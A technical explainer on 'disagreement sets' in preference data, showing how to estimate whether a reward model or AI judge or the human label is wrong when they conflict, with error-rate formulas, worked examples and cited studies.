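# Disagreement Sets: Studying the Cases Where a Model's Preference Contradicts the Human Label

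## What a disagreement set is and why it is worth isolating

Developers of AI chatbots train and test them partly on human preferences. A person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and records which response is better. Developers then fit a model to thousands of these choices so that it can judge far more pairs than people could. A disagreement set contains the pairs on which the model prefers the response that the human marked as worse. Researchers isolate these pairs and read them to learn how the model errs, and quite often they find that the human erred instead.

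### One pair, two replies

The unit of this work is the response pair, which consists of one prompt and two candidate responses. The human label is a record of which response a person chose as the better one. Preference datasets call that response "chosen" and the other "rejected". These terms describe only the labeller's choice, which may not be the better response.

A pair from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, a widely used public collection of human labels, shows the difference. A user agrees that board games are a great idea for a date and asks what other activities the chatbot would recommend. The chosen reply goes back to board games. The rejected reply suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) describe this pair in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* and attribute the label to human error, because only the rejected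 reply answers the question.

The model compared with the human label can be a reward model or an AI judge. A reward model is a language model modified to output a single score for a response and trained on human labels. An AI judge is an ordinary language model instructed to read both responses and name the better one. If either model prefers dancing and hiking to more board games, the pair enters that model's disagreement set.

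In another pair from the same data, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen reply suggests talking with the dog and letting it say what it needs, while the rejected reply recommends a large dog bed, a throw pillow and toys. Yeh and colleagues ran eight reward models on the data, and all eight scored the rejected reply higher.

### How the models come to a preference

A reward model never sees a correct score. It sees only which of two responses a person chose, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to the choice. In the form that RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives, with r for the score and σ for the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

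P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Equal scores give the chosen response a 50% probability of being preferred. A 2-point lead raises that to 88%, and a 2-point deficit lowers it to 12%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on score differences. Because the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, adding the same amount to both scores for a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 3 can mean different quality on different prompts. The size of the gap is the model's margin, which measures how strongly it prefers one response.

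The formula also determines how strongly each pair affects the model during training. The effect is proportional to one minus the probability the model currently gives the recorded choice, so a pair with a gap of −2 has about seven times the effect of a pair with a gap of +2. If the model's initial preference contradicts the board-games label, training on that label moves the model strongly in the wrong direction.

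A trained model can still disagree with labels it has seen, because the same parameters have to score all the pairs. If thousands of other labels favour replies that answer the question, the model will usually go against a single label that favours the opposite. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. A reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on the helpful-and-harmless data, among other sets, scored the rejected response above the chosen one in 26% of that data's 160,800 pairs. An earlier version that had not trained on these labels did so in 43%. Training therefore removed much of the disagreement but left the model well short of full agreement with its own training data.

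An AI judge needs only a prompt, with no training on the labels. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) prints a prompt that instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, and to ignore the order and length of the responses. The judge first writes a short explanation, then gives one of five verdicts: A significantly better, A slightly better, a tie, B slightly better, or B significantly better. This scale gives a rough margin of preference between the two responses. Much of the literature on AI judges presents evidence that order and length often influence their verdicts despite such instructions.

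### The definition, and the four things that can happen

For a reward model, the formal definition is short. A pair belongs to the disagreement set when

r(chosen) < r(rejected)

and to the agreement set when the inequality runs the other way. For an AI judge, the named winner takes the place of the higher score. The usual accuracy figure for a reward model is the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher; *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts an exact tie as half. Ties aside, then, accuracy is simply the size of the agreement set divided by the total. A model with 74% accuracy has a disagreement set that makes up 26% of the data.

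The inequality does not depend on which response is actually better. Suppose one response is better and a careful reviewer could tell which. The label and the model can then each be right or wrong. The counts in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Human label | Model | Where the pair lands | Pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | agreement set | 700 |
| wrong | right | disagreement set, through label error | 100 |
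| right | wrong | disagreement set, through model error | 150 |
| wrong | wrong | agreement set, as a shared error | 50 |

The disagreement set contains the two middle rows, mixed together. A standard evaluation would report 75% accuracy for this model, because it agrees with the label on 750 pairs. Its true accuracy is 80%, because the evaluation marks it wrong on 100 pairs where it was right and the label was wrong, and marks it right on 50 where both were wrong. Other counts would produce the same 75%. All 250 disagreements could be label errors, with the model making no mistakes at all, or all 250 could be model errors.

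The shared errors in the last row never appear in the disagreement set. With only two responses to choose from, a model and a labeller who are both wrong have made the same choice, so their error looks just like a correct agreement. There is reason to expect such errors from reward models, because they learn from labels. If labellers lean towards confident-sounding replies, a model that fits their choices well will lean the same way, and the pairs where this leads both to the wrong choice will be in the agreement set.

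### What a single accuracy figure hides

Even if the labels were perfect, we would learn little about a disagreement set's contents from its size. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, had three AI judges, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, choose between responses in 27,734 pairs that carried human labels. The judges agreed with the humans at similar rates, roughly 70%, but disagreed with them in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned furthest towards responses that refuse a sensitive request, and was the only judge to mark a response down for taking a personal stance without a disclaimer about being an AI. GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than the humans did. Someone comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's should care a good deal about GPT-5.1's preference,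 and perhaps not at all about Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

The accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a model's preferences are stable. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, also tests whether a model keeps its ranking when the prompt is reworded. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a dedicated reward model, picked the right response in 69.97% of pairs. Qwen3-235B, a large general model, picked it in 69.77% when asked to rank all the candidates at once. Despite this similar accuracy, the reward model scored 58% on consistency across paraphrases and the general model scored 16%. Much of any one disagreement set for the general model would therefore depend on how the prompts happened to be worded.

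The same goes for damaged training labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on the helpful-and-harmless data after swapping a random share of the labels, from none to half. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average margin of one model, and swapping 33% halved that of a larger one, while accuracy showed little sign of the damage. The correlation between score and response length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when the labels were pure noise. A habit like favoring longer responses becomes visible when someone compares the disagreements side by side.

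Disagreements also differ in how they affect training. Developers use reward models mainly to train other language models, and Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which scoring errors matter for that purpose. This training makes a language model more likely to produce responses that score above its current average. If the reward model ranks two responses the wrong way round but scores both below that average, neither becomes more likely, and the error usually does no harm. A high score for a bad response is far worse, because the language model learns to produce it. Some errors even help, because a merely decent response that the language model already produces often can delay further improvement for a very long time, and wrongly scoring it low avoids that delay.

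The proofs cover a simplified language model, so much of the evidence comes from the experiments. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 different reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for the truth, to test whether more accurate reward models produced better language models. The relationship was weak. They also tested an adjusted accuracy that discounts harmless errors, which in effect sorts the disagreement set by likely harm before counting it. This usually did better than standard accuracy, but no version reached a correlation of 0.4 with the improvement in the language model, which leaves most of the variation unexplained, and in some settings the correlation was negative.

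### Why reading disagreements is efficient

Reading the disagreement set is a faster way to find a model's mistakes than reading pairs drawn at random. With the counts in the table above, the model is wrong on three in five pairs in the disagreement set, compared with one in five overall. A researcher who carefully judges the same number of pairs will therefore find, on average, three times as many errors in the disagreement set.

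The advantage does not hang on those invented counts. Write m for the model's error rate and e for the error rate of the labels, and suppose that the two err independently. The share of model errors within the disagreement set is then

m(1 − e) / [ m(1 − e) + e(1 − m) ]

and this is larger than m whenever e is below one half. In other words, labels that are right more often than wrong are good enough to make the set richer in model errors than a random sample. Errors that model and labellers tend to share weaken the effect, since those pairs drop out of the set.

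A study of factual correctness, not preference, gives the clearest example of how quickly reading disagreements can reveal patterns in them. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) used an AI judge to grade the individual fields of machine-written bibliography entries, and a human annotator regraded 521 of them. The two differed on 102. Reading those cases, about a fifth of the sample, was enough to find two patterns that accounted for 66 of them, or about two thirds. One pattern concerned the entry type, and the other concerned identifiers that pointed to a paper's preprint instead of its published version, or the reverse. Preferences are messier than bibliographies, so two patterns will probably not often explain such a large share of preference disagreements.

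Still, disagreements over preference are partly systematic. *DSArena* (2026) compared human votes with AI judges' verdicts on reports written by data-science agents, which are AI systems that analyse a dataset and write up the results. The humans and judges disagreed on roughly a third of the comparisons. In a sample of 500, humans favoured reports with more figures and more pages noticeably more often than the judges did, but differed little from them on word count and number of tables. The disagreements also affected how the agents ranked. Rankings based on human votes and on the judges' verdicts matched only weakly to moderately, so an evaluator who replaced the voters with a judge would have recommended different systems.

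### The label is fallible too

The *DSArena* result may reflect the judges' failings, or the voters may have been too easily impressed by charts. Comparing features cannot show which explanation is right. The same uncertainty applies to every disagreement set, because the human labels that define it can be wrong. The share of disagreements in which the label is wrong varies with the data and the model, and is sometimes large.

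This problem grows as models improve. With a label error rate of 15% and a model error rate of 20%, the formula above implies that 59% of the disagreement set consists of model errors. If the model's error rate falls to 5%, that share falls to 23%. The set is still a much better place to look for model errors than a random sample, but more than three quarters of it now consists of labelling errors. Treating every disagreement as a model error would be wrong in most cases, and retraining the model to remove the disagreements would teach it the labellers' mistakes.

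Revel and colleagues ran into this ambiguity with their 26%. Disagreement was more likely where the rejected response had attractive qualities, such as harmlessness, or the chosen response had obvious flaws, such as sexually explicit content. That pattern suggests the problem is in the labels. They also had GPT-4 Turbo rate the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on most pairs it rated the two alike. Where its ratings differed, they agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked the human way both before and after training on the data, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked against the human both times. When two separately trained models reject the same labels, that is decent evidence against those labels, but it is not conclusive, because language models learn from overlapping text and may share preferences that people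 don't have. For pairs with very similar responses, Revel and colleagues left open whether the human choices were noisy or the reward model was too coarse to tell the responses apart.

Some pairs do not fit the four-row table because the responses are about equally good or because labellers want different things. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on questions from two Reddit forums, one for legal and one for academic advice, where the human label comes from Reddit users. Agreement fell to about 30%, well below the 50% expected by chance. On the legal questions, users rewarded replies that pointed to outside resources or urged people to act for themselves, and GPT-5.1 marked such replies down. Interpreting the 70% disagreement rate requires adjudication, a fresh review of each pair by someone who can decide for either response or for neither, because the model isn't necessarily wrong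 whenever it disagrees with the label.

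## How often the label, and not the model, is wrong

We can estimate how many cases in a disagreement set are labelling mistakes before reading any of them, using the error rates of the labels, e, and the model, m. Both rates are hard to measure in practice, but the calculation is short.

### From two error rates to the make-up of the set

Suppose again that every pair has a better response and that labels and model err independently. The label alone is wrong with probability e(1 − m), and the model alone with probability m(1 − e), so disagreements occur at the rate

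e(1 − m) + m(1 − e)

and dividing the first term by the second gives the odds that the label is the wrong one:

[e / (1 − e)] / [m / (1 − m)]

If the labels and the model are wrong equally often, half of the disagreements are label errors, whether both are wrong on 2% of pairs or on 40%. If the labels are wrong more often than the model, most of the disagreements are label errors.

In 1,000 pairs with a label error rate of e = 0.25 and a model error rate of m = 0.15, the label alone is wrong on about 213 and the model alone on about 112. About 65% of these 325 disagreements are label errors.

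The disagreement set contains three quarters of the model's mistakes, because the label is right on 75% of pairs. These mistakes make up 35% of the set, compared with 15% of random pairs. The other 37 or so are shared errors, where the label is also wrong, and they are among the 675 pairs in the agreement set.

### Better models make the same labels a worse yardstick

Now keep the labels as they are and change the model.

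| Model error rate | Disagreements per 1,000 pairs | Label errors | Model errors | Label-error share | Accuracy measured against the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 425 | 162 | 263 | 38% | 57.5% |
| 15% | 325 | 213 | 112 | 65% | 67.5% |
| 5% | 275 | 237 | 38 | 86% | 72.5% |
| 0% | 250 | 250 | 0 | 100% | 75% |

Cutting the model's error rate from 15% to 5% removes two thirds of its errors but only 50 of the 325 disagreements. A flawless model would still disagree with the labels on 250 pairs. Each percentage point of real improvement raises the measured accuracy by 1 − 2e points, which is half a point here and zero when e reaches 50%. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) converts scores from machine-made correctness labels into scores on human ones under a similar independence assumption, and the same limit applies. If the two kinds of label match only half the time, the estimated accuracy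 is 50% whatever the original score.

The advantage of reading disagreements over random pairs grows as the model improves. A hundred disagreements contain about 62 model errors for the weakest model in the table, 35 for the middle one and 14 for the 5% model. A hundred random pairs contain 35, 15 and 5 for the same models, so the ratio rises from 1.8 to 2.7.

On some physics benchmarks, nearly all of a strong model's apparent errors are caused by flaws in the benchmark. The labels there are reference answers to exam-style problems, so they record factual correctness, not preference. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had received a failing mark. On the three question sets drawn from public sources, the physicists blamed the model in only 4 of 152 cases. Many of the other failures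 occurred because automatic graders did not recognise an equivalent formula. On the undergraduate set, though, the question or the reference answer was defective in 18 of 22 cases. The audit covered only questions that the model always failed, which probably raised that share, since a strong model will fail a question every time if the answer key is wrong.

Labels can also get worse in absolute terms. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark in which industry professionals compare work by people with work by AI models. It found that professionals agreed most with each other, and with the benchmark's automated grader, when the AI's work was weak and easy to tell from a person's. Better chatbots produce pairs that are closer in quality, and people make more mistakes on those pairs. A developer who improves the chatbot and the reward model together should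 therefore expect e to rise while m falls, and both changes increase the share of disagreements in which the label is wrong.

### Hard pairs fill the set

The independence assumption fails when some pairs are harder than others. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) includes two pairs of summaries of online posts, each with 22 human votes. In one pair, both summaries are about whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones on a road trip across the US, and the votes split 11 to 11. In the other, all 22 people chose the same summary. A model is also more likely to choose wrongly on the road trip pair.

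Suppose that half of 1,000 pairs are easy, with e = 0.05 and m = 0.02, and half are hard, with e = 0.45 and m = 0.30. The easy half produces 34 disagreements and the hard half 240, so about 88% of the set comes from the hard half. The average error rates are 25% for the labels and 16% for the model, almost the same as in the example above. The formula predicts 330 disagreements and 40 shared errors from those averages, but the actual numbers are 274 and 68. The set therefore contains 57% of the model's errors instead of 75%. Label and model err independently within each half, and they share more errors than the formula predicts only because both are wrong more often on hard pairs.

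Label errors make up 66% of the cases, close to the predicted 64%, so the formula still works as a guide to how often the label is wrong. But the mix of cases a reviewer sees changes, and most of the 274 are pairs on which labellers do little better than chance. Fewer than 10 are model errors on easy pairs, which are probably the errors a developer would most like to hear about.

Real preference data has much the same structure. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the helpful-and-harmless data and sorted held-out pairs by the models' average margin in favour of the chosen response. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest margin, but on only 54.4% of pairs with a margin near zero. GPT-4 can be wrong too, but two rather different kinds of model had difficulty with the same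 pairs. In one near-zero pair, a user wants help with a running routine, and the responses are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" These are so close that a careful reviewer would have little reason to reverse the label, whichever response it favoured.

### Errors that labellers and models share

Shared biases have a stronger effect than difficulty. If s is the rate of shared errors, the disagreement set contains label errors at the rate e − s and model errors at the rate m − s. Each shared error removes one label error and one model error from the set, so the difference between the two rates is e − m whatever s is. Whichever of the label and the model errs more often is therefore at fault in most of the set, whether or not their errors are independent.

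In the example of 1,000 pairs, assuming independent errors gave about 37 shared errors. If a common bias raises that to 80, the set shrinks to 240 pairs, of which 170 (71%) are label errors and 70 are model errors. The set then contains fewer than half of the model's errors. In the extreme case, where all 150 model errors are shared, the set consists of 100 label errors, and even a perfect review of it would find no model errors.

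Image classification is one of the few fields where the overlap can be measured, because people have twice relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection whose labels are again factual. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found wrong labels on 11.1% of all the images, on 28% of those where a single classifier, ResNet-50, contradicted the label, and on 61% of those where all 66 classifiers in one group did. ResNet-50 contradicted the label on about a quarter of the images, which implies that it contradicted only about 63% of the wrong labels. On the other 37%, it gave the same wrong answer as the label, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent, since there are 1,000 possible answers. ResNet-50 learned from labels of the same kind and evidently learned some of their mistakes.

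*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that labellers tend to choose longer responses and reward agreement with the user's beliefs, and that reward models pick up the preference for length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon, vagueness or list formatting, and compared reward models' choices with the majority of three human judgements. The models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for list formatting. The reward models' training data may explain the difference, because when only one of two responses was structured as a list, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

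Whether a preference for lists is a mistake depends on the reader. When it is a mistake, it will add few cases to a reward model's disagreement set, while a preference for jargon will add many. A disagreement set can also reveal a bias in one model and miss the same bias in another. In the study, AI judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people, while the reward models stayed close to the human rate.

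The labels and the model's choices alone are not enough to determine s. With 325 disagreements per 1,000 pairs and a label error rate of 25%, the model's error rate could be anything from 7.5% (no shared errors) to 57.5% (the model repeats every label error and adds many of its own). Narrowing this range requires an assumption. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) states the usual one, that the judge's verdict and the human label are independent given the correct answer. Under that assumption, the model's error rate in the example is again 15%. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking label quality, does not assume this. When a person and an AI agree, it allows for both a correct label and a shared bias as explanations, and updates the probability of each as more judgements come in.

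### What agreement between labellers reveals about their errors

Measuring e directly requires knowing which response in each pair is better, so researchers usually report how often two labellers agree, which is easier to measure. In the older datasets this was about 60–70%. Wang and colleagues cite 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. More recent figures are not clearly higher. The professionals in GDPval, who averaged over an hour per comparison, agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a clear choice as half an agreement. Judges of persuasiveness in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

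Two labellers who err independently at the same rate agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An error rate of 25% gives an agreement of 62.5%, almost exactly the Anthropic figure, so 25% is a reasonable value for the running example. OpenAI's agreement of 72.6% corresponds to an error rate of about 16%, and an agreement of 56% corresponds to an error rate of about 33%.

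These conversions are rough, because agreement sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on accuracy. The two groups may differ in skill. If Anthropic's researchers erred on only 10% of pairs, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of 34% for the crowd workers. Pairs may also differ in difficulty. The half-easy, half-hard collection above would show 70.5% agreement, which converts to an error rate of 18%, although the true average is 25%. Agreement also rises when labellers share a bias towards long responses, which doesn't make them more accurate, and falls when they want different things from a chatbot, even though neither is mistaken.

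Adding more labellers doesn't help if most of them make the same mistake. If each person is right with probability p, the majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.4 it is 35%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that larger crowds were wrong more often where individuals were usually wrong, though it studied a detection task and not preferences. Agreement reached through discussion doesn't necessarily mean the label is right either. Gooding and Mansoor recount that researchers comparing summaries agreed on 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% after discussing the cases. Some presumably noticed something they had missed, and others may just have given way.

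Asking the same person twice removes differences in taste. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The rest were not all reversals, because the scale included "about the same". The sample is small, but these people were the best placed to know what they wanted, and they failed to repeat their choice about a third of the time. This test can't detect a bias that a person has on both days.

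Much of the disagreement between labellers is about whether either response is better, not which one. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. In 63% of the cases where two of them differed, one declared a tie and the other chose a side. Where both chose a side, their average kappa was 0.68. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If people chose the two sides about equally often, 0.68 corresponds to 84% raw agreement and an error rate of roughly 9%. The pattern is stronger in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where two people comparing research ideas gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time but opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. Many preference datasets don't allow ties, so labellers have to choose a side even on these pairs,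 and the dataset doesn't distinguish those choices from firmer ones.

On clear-cut pairs, e can be small. The benchmark *PlaylistEval* (2026) pairs a better and a worse answer about very long videos, and 93% of individual human ratings favored the answer intended to be better. If e = 0.07 and the model errs on 15% of pairs, label errors would make up only 30% of the disagreements.

Some published noise estimates count disagreements between a model and the labels, so they do not measure e directly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports estimated noise of 39% in the helpful-and-harmless data, 48% in SHP (built from Reddit) and under 4% in HelpSteer. These figures come from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels contradicted by a trained model's predictions. Using the flagged share as e would count the model's errors as labelling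 errors.

### Human agreement as a baseline for the model

Agreement between people becomes more useful next to the agreement between people and the model. If all errors are independent and labellers err at the same rate, the model agrees with a labeller more often than a second labeller does by

(e − m)(1 − 2e)

If labels are right more than half the time and errors are independent, the model agrees with a person more often than two people agree with each other exactly when the model errs less often than a person. Evaluators can therefore learn whether the model or the label is wrong in most of the disagreements without settling any of them. If people share biases that the model lacks, they will agree with each other more often, and the comparison will make the model look less accurate than it is.

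Several recent studies find that people agree with each other about as often as they agree with a model. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) had people and an AI judge decide whether a chatbot had held its position or given way under philosophical argument, which is a classification task and not a preference. On the same 30 items, kappa was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between the people and the judge. The two people agreed on 21 items, but a sample this small is consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 54% to 86%.

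Au and Noronha conclude that most of the disagreement comes from ambiguous cases and not from a systematic failure of the judge. The similar kappas don't rule out a systematic failure. A person who guesses on half of the items is wrong on 25% of them, and so is a judge with a fixed prejudice about one quarter of the items. But the judge's mistakes all have the same cause, which a developer could find and fix. The finding that most disagreements fell between neighbouring labels is better evidence for Au and Noronha's conclusion.

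Casu and colleagues do use preferences. They scored each annotator against the other four, in the same way as they scored the AI judges. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.299 to 0.407, with a mean of 0.341, and the best judge reached 0.316. They say that disagreement among annotators sets the ceiling on this task, but a perfect judge could score above it. If each labeller is wrong on 25% of pairs (e = 0.25), two labellers agree on 62.5% of pairs, while a judge that is never wrong agrees with each of them on 75%, because only the labeller makes mistakes.

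In GDPval, the automated grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, five percentage points less than the professionals agreed with each other. If we treat the half-credit for ties as ordinary agreement, the formulas above give an error rate of roughly 18% for the professionals and 26% for the grader. The professional would then be wrong in about 38% of the disagreements, even though professionals make fewer errors than the grader. Some of what counts as error here is surely a difference in taste.

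The comparison is fair only if the model and the second labeller are measured against the same target. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the AI judge matched the human majority 72% of the time, compared with 56% agreement between individuals, but a majority vote averages out some individual mistakes and is easier to agree with. With e = 0.25, someone exactly as error-prone as the labellers would agree with one of them on 62.5% of pairs and with the majority of three on about 67%. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a similar result and warns against reading it as a like-for-like comparison.

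Agreement among AI judges is a poor substitute for either figure because models can make the same mistakes. The two judges in *Distill, Debate, Discover* gave identical verdicts 82% of the time, far more often than the people did. But in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two language models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models.

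A training experiment gives less direct evidence about whether the labels or the model are wrong more often. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed every label that a reward model disagreed with, which was 25% of the helpful-and-harmless data and 20% of a dataset of summaries. The resulting labels all match the reward model's choices, so their error rate is the reward model's error rate. On the helpful-and-harmless data, language models trained on the reversed labels beat the model they started from 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for those trained on the original labels. On summaries, the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%. *RLTHF* infers that the reversal corrected more labels than it broke, which would mean that the original label was wrong in most of the disagreements in each dataset. The gain on summaries is too small to be strong evidence. The inference is plausible for the helpful-and-harmless data,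 but labels that all follow one model's preferences are also more consistent, and a language model may learn more easily from consistent labels even when they are no more accurate.

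## Building the set

The size and contents of a disagreement set also depend on how a researcher builds it. When Yeh and colleagues compared the helpful-and-harmless labels with eight reward models, all eight contradicted the label on 7% of pairs, and at least one did on 63%. Much of the difference between a small set and a large one consists of false disagreements, which are pairs where the model or the labeller had no real preference between the responses. Some construction choices remove these pairs, others add them, and a few also remove real errors.

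### Pairs the model has not trained on

A reward model can memorise wrong labels. If it trains on the board-games pair for long enough, it can learn that one label without changing how it scores other replies about dates. The pair then moves to the agreement set, so the disagreement set no longer includes that label error. Memorisation can also remove correctly labelled pairs that the model would have got wrong if it hadn't trained on them.

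Reward models rarely memorise all of their training labels. The ten that Wang and colleagues trained still favoured the rejected response in an average of about 25% of their own training pairs. A disagreement set built from training pairs is therefore usable, but you can't tell from it which disagreements are missing because the model memorised the label.

The simplest remedy is to use only pairs held back from training. Someone who wants to check all the labels can use cross-validation, which splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three, scores the fourth, and repeats until every part has been scored. With the 160,800 helpful-and-harmless pairs, each of the four models would train on 120,600 pairs and score the other 40,200.

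Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, built a general method for finding wrong labels from a model's predictions on items it hadn't trained on. Probabilities for items it had trained on would be over-confident, as *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) explains. Confident learning is stricter than flagging every item whose label differs from the model's top answer. It first calculates the average probability the model gives "dog" on photos labelled "dog". If that average is 0.8, it flags a photo labelled "fox" as a likely dog only when the model gives "dog" a probability of at least 0.8. This corrects for a model that is too confident about dogs in general.

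Response pairs have only two classes, "first response better" and "second response better". If the order of the responses is random, the reward model's average probability for the recorded choice is about the same in both classes, and confident learning reduces to a single margin threshold. If that average is 0.65, the method flags a pair when the rejected response has a probability of at least 0.65, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.6 points in reward.

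Northcutt and colleagues also assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This is reasonable for animals, since people mistake leopards for jaguars more often than for bathtubs. For response pairs, it would mean that labellers err equally often on easy and hard pairs, which they don't. For this reason, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) judged standard methods for noisy labels poorly suited to preferences after trying them in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*. Cross-validated predictions don't rely on this assumption, so a researcher can keep them and drop the rest of the method.

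Even held-out pairs may not be new to the model. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited 400,000 scanned documents labeled by document type, which is a fact rather than a preference, and found that 35.2% of the test documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. Preference datasets can have the same problem when several pairs share a prompt, so all pairs with the same prompt should go into the same part of the split.

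Cross-validation also can't remove a mistake that runs through the whole dataset. If labellers favour long responses everywhere, a model learns this from three parts of the data and applies it to the fourth. Larson and Leach put the share of wrong labels at about 10.5%. Flagging every disagreement between a model and the labels found only 23.5% to 38.4% of these errors, and the models had presumably learned many of the rest. Confident learning with default settings found less than a quarter. Between 38.3% and 53.3% of the flagged disagreements were label errors.

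Cross-validation works better for finding wrong labels than for studying one finished model, because the predictions come from four different models, each trained on less data. Held-out pairs work better for studying a finished reward model. An AI judge normally isn't trained on the labels, although its training text may include a popular public dataset.

### Asking an AI judge in both orders

A reward model scores each response separately, so their order can't affect the scores. An AI judge reads both responses in one prompt and may favour one because of its position. Suppose a judge has a real preference on 800 of 1,000 pairs and contradicts the label on 200 of those 800. On the remaining 200 pairs, it picks whichever response comes first.

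If the order is random, about 100 of those 200 picks contradict the label. The disagreement set then has 300 pairs, a third of them false, and the judge's measured accuracy is 70%. The result is worse if a script always passes the chosen response first, which is easy to do by accident when the data file lists it first. All 200 picks then match the label, and measured accuracy rises to 80%. It falls to 60% if the rejected response always comes first.

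The remedy is to show the model every pair twice, once in each order, and keep only the pairs where it prefers the same response both times. In the example, this leaves 800 pairs, of which 200 are disagreements, for an accuracy of 75%.

Requiring the judge to pick the same response in both orders removes only some of its guesses. A judge that picks at random will choose the same response twice on half of the pairs, and half of those choices will contradict the label, so a quarter of the guessed pairs still enter the disagreement set. Asking twice in each order and requiring all four verdicts to match reduces this to one in sixteen.

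Most of the inconsistent pairs are probably close calls, but not all. If one response is clearly better and the judge's verdict still changes with the order, that is a model error, and the rule has removed it from the data. The inconsistent pairs are therefore worth storing separately, and their number is worth reporting. If the judge gives probabilities, another option is to average them over the two orders instead of discarding the pair. If response A gets 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 60%, and the pair stays in the data as a weak preference for A.

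### Ties and forced choices

Forced choices also add false disagreements. Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 of the helpful-and-harmless pairs with four options: the chosen response is better, the rejected response is better, both are good, or both are bad. "Both are bad" was a common answer in the harmlessness half of the sample. In some of these pairs, both responses gave usable advice on cheating in an exam.

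When nothing of substance separates two responses, the original labeller still had to pick one, and a reward model almost never gives both exactly the same score. The label and the model will therefore contradict each other on about half of these pairs. If 200 of 1,000 pairs are like this, even a flawless model would have around 100 false disagreements.

Yeh and colleagues recommend offering "both are bad" as an option when collecting labels. Nobody can recover missing ties from existing labels, but an AI judge can have a tie option even if the labellers had none. Pairs that only the judge or only the labeller called a tie need a category of their own. If the judge declared the tie, the pair doesn't belong in the disagreement set, because the judge has not preferred the rejected response, or in the agreement set, because the labeller may have seen a difference that the judge missed. If the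 labeller declared the tie, there is no chosen response for the model's preference to contradict.

### Setting a margin threshold

For reward models, a small margin can be treated as a tie. A researcher might keep only the pairs on which the rejected response leads by a wide margin. This removes the pairs with margins near zero, where GPT-4 matched the human label little more often than chance. On the 500 pairs where Wang and colleagues' reward models most strongly favoured the rejected response, GPT-4 matched the label only 16.4% of the time. In one strongly disputed pair from the training data, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one." The rejected response is a paragraph of sensible study advice, and the reward models score it 5.86 points higher on average.

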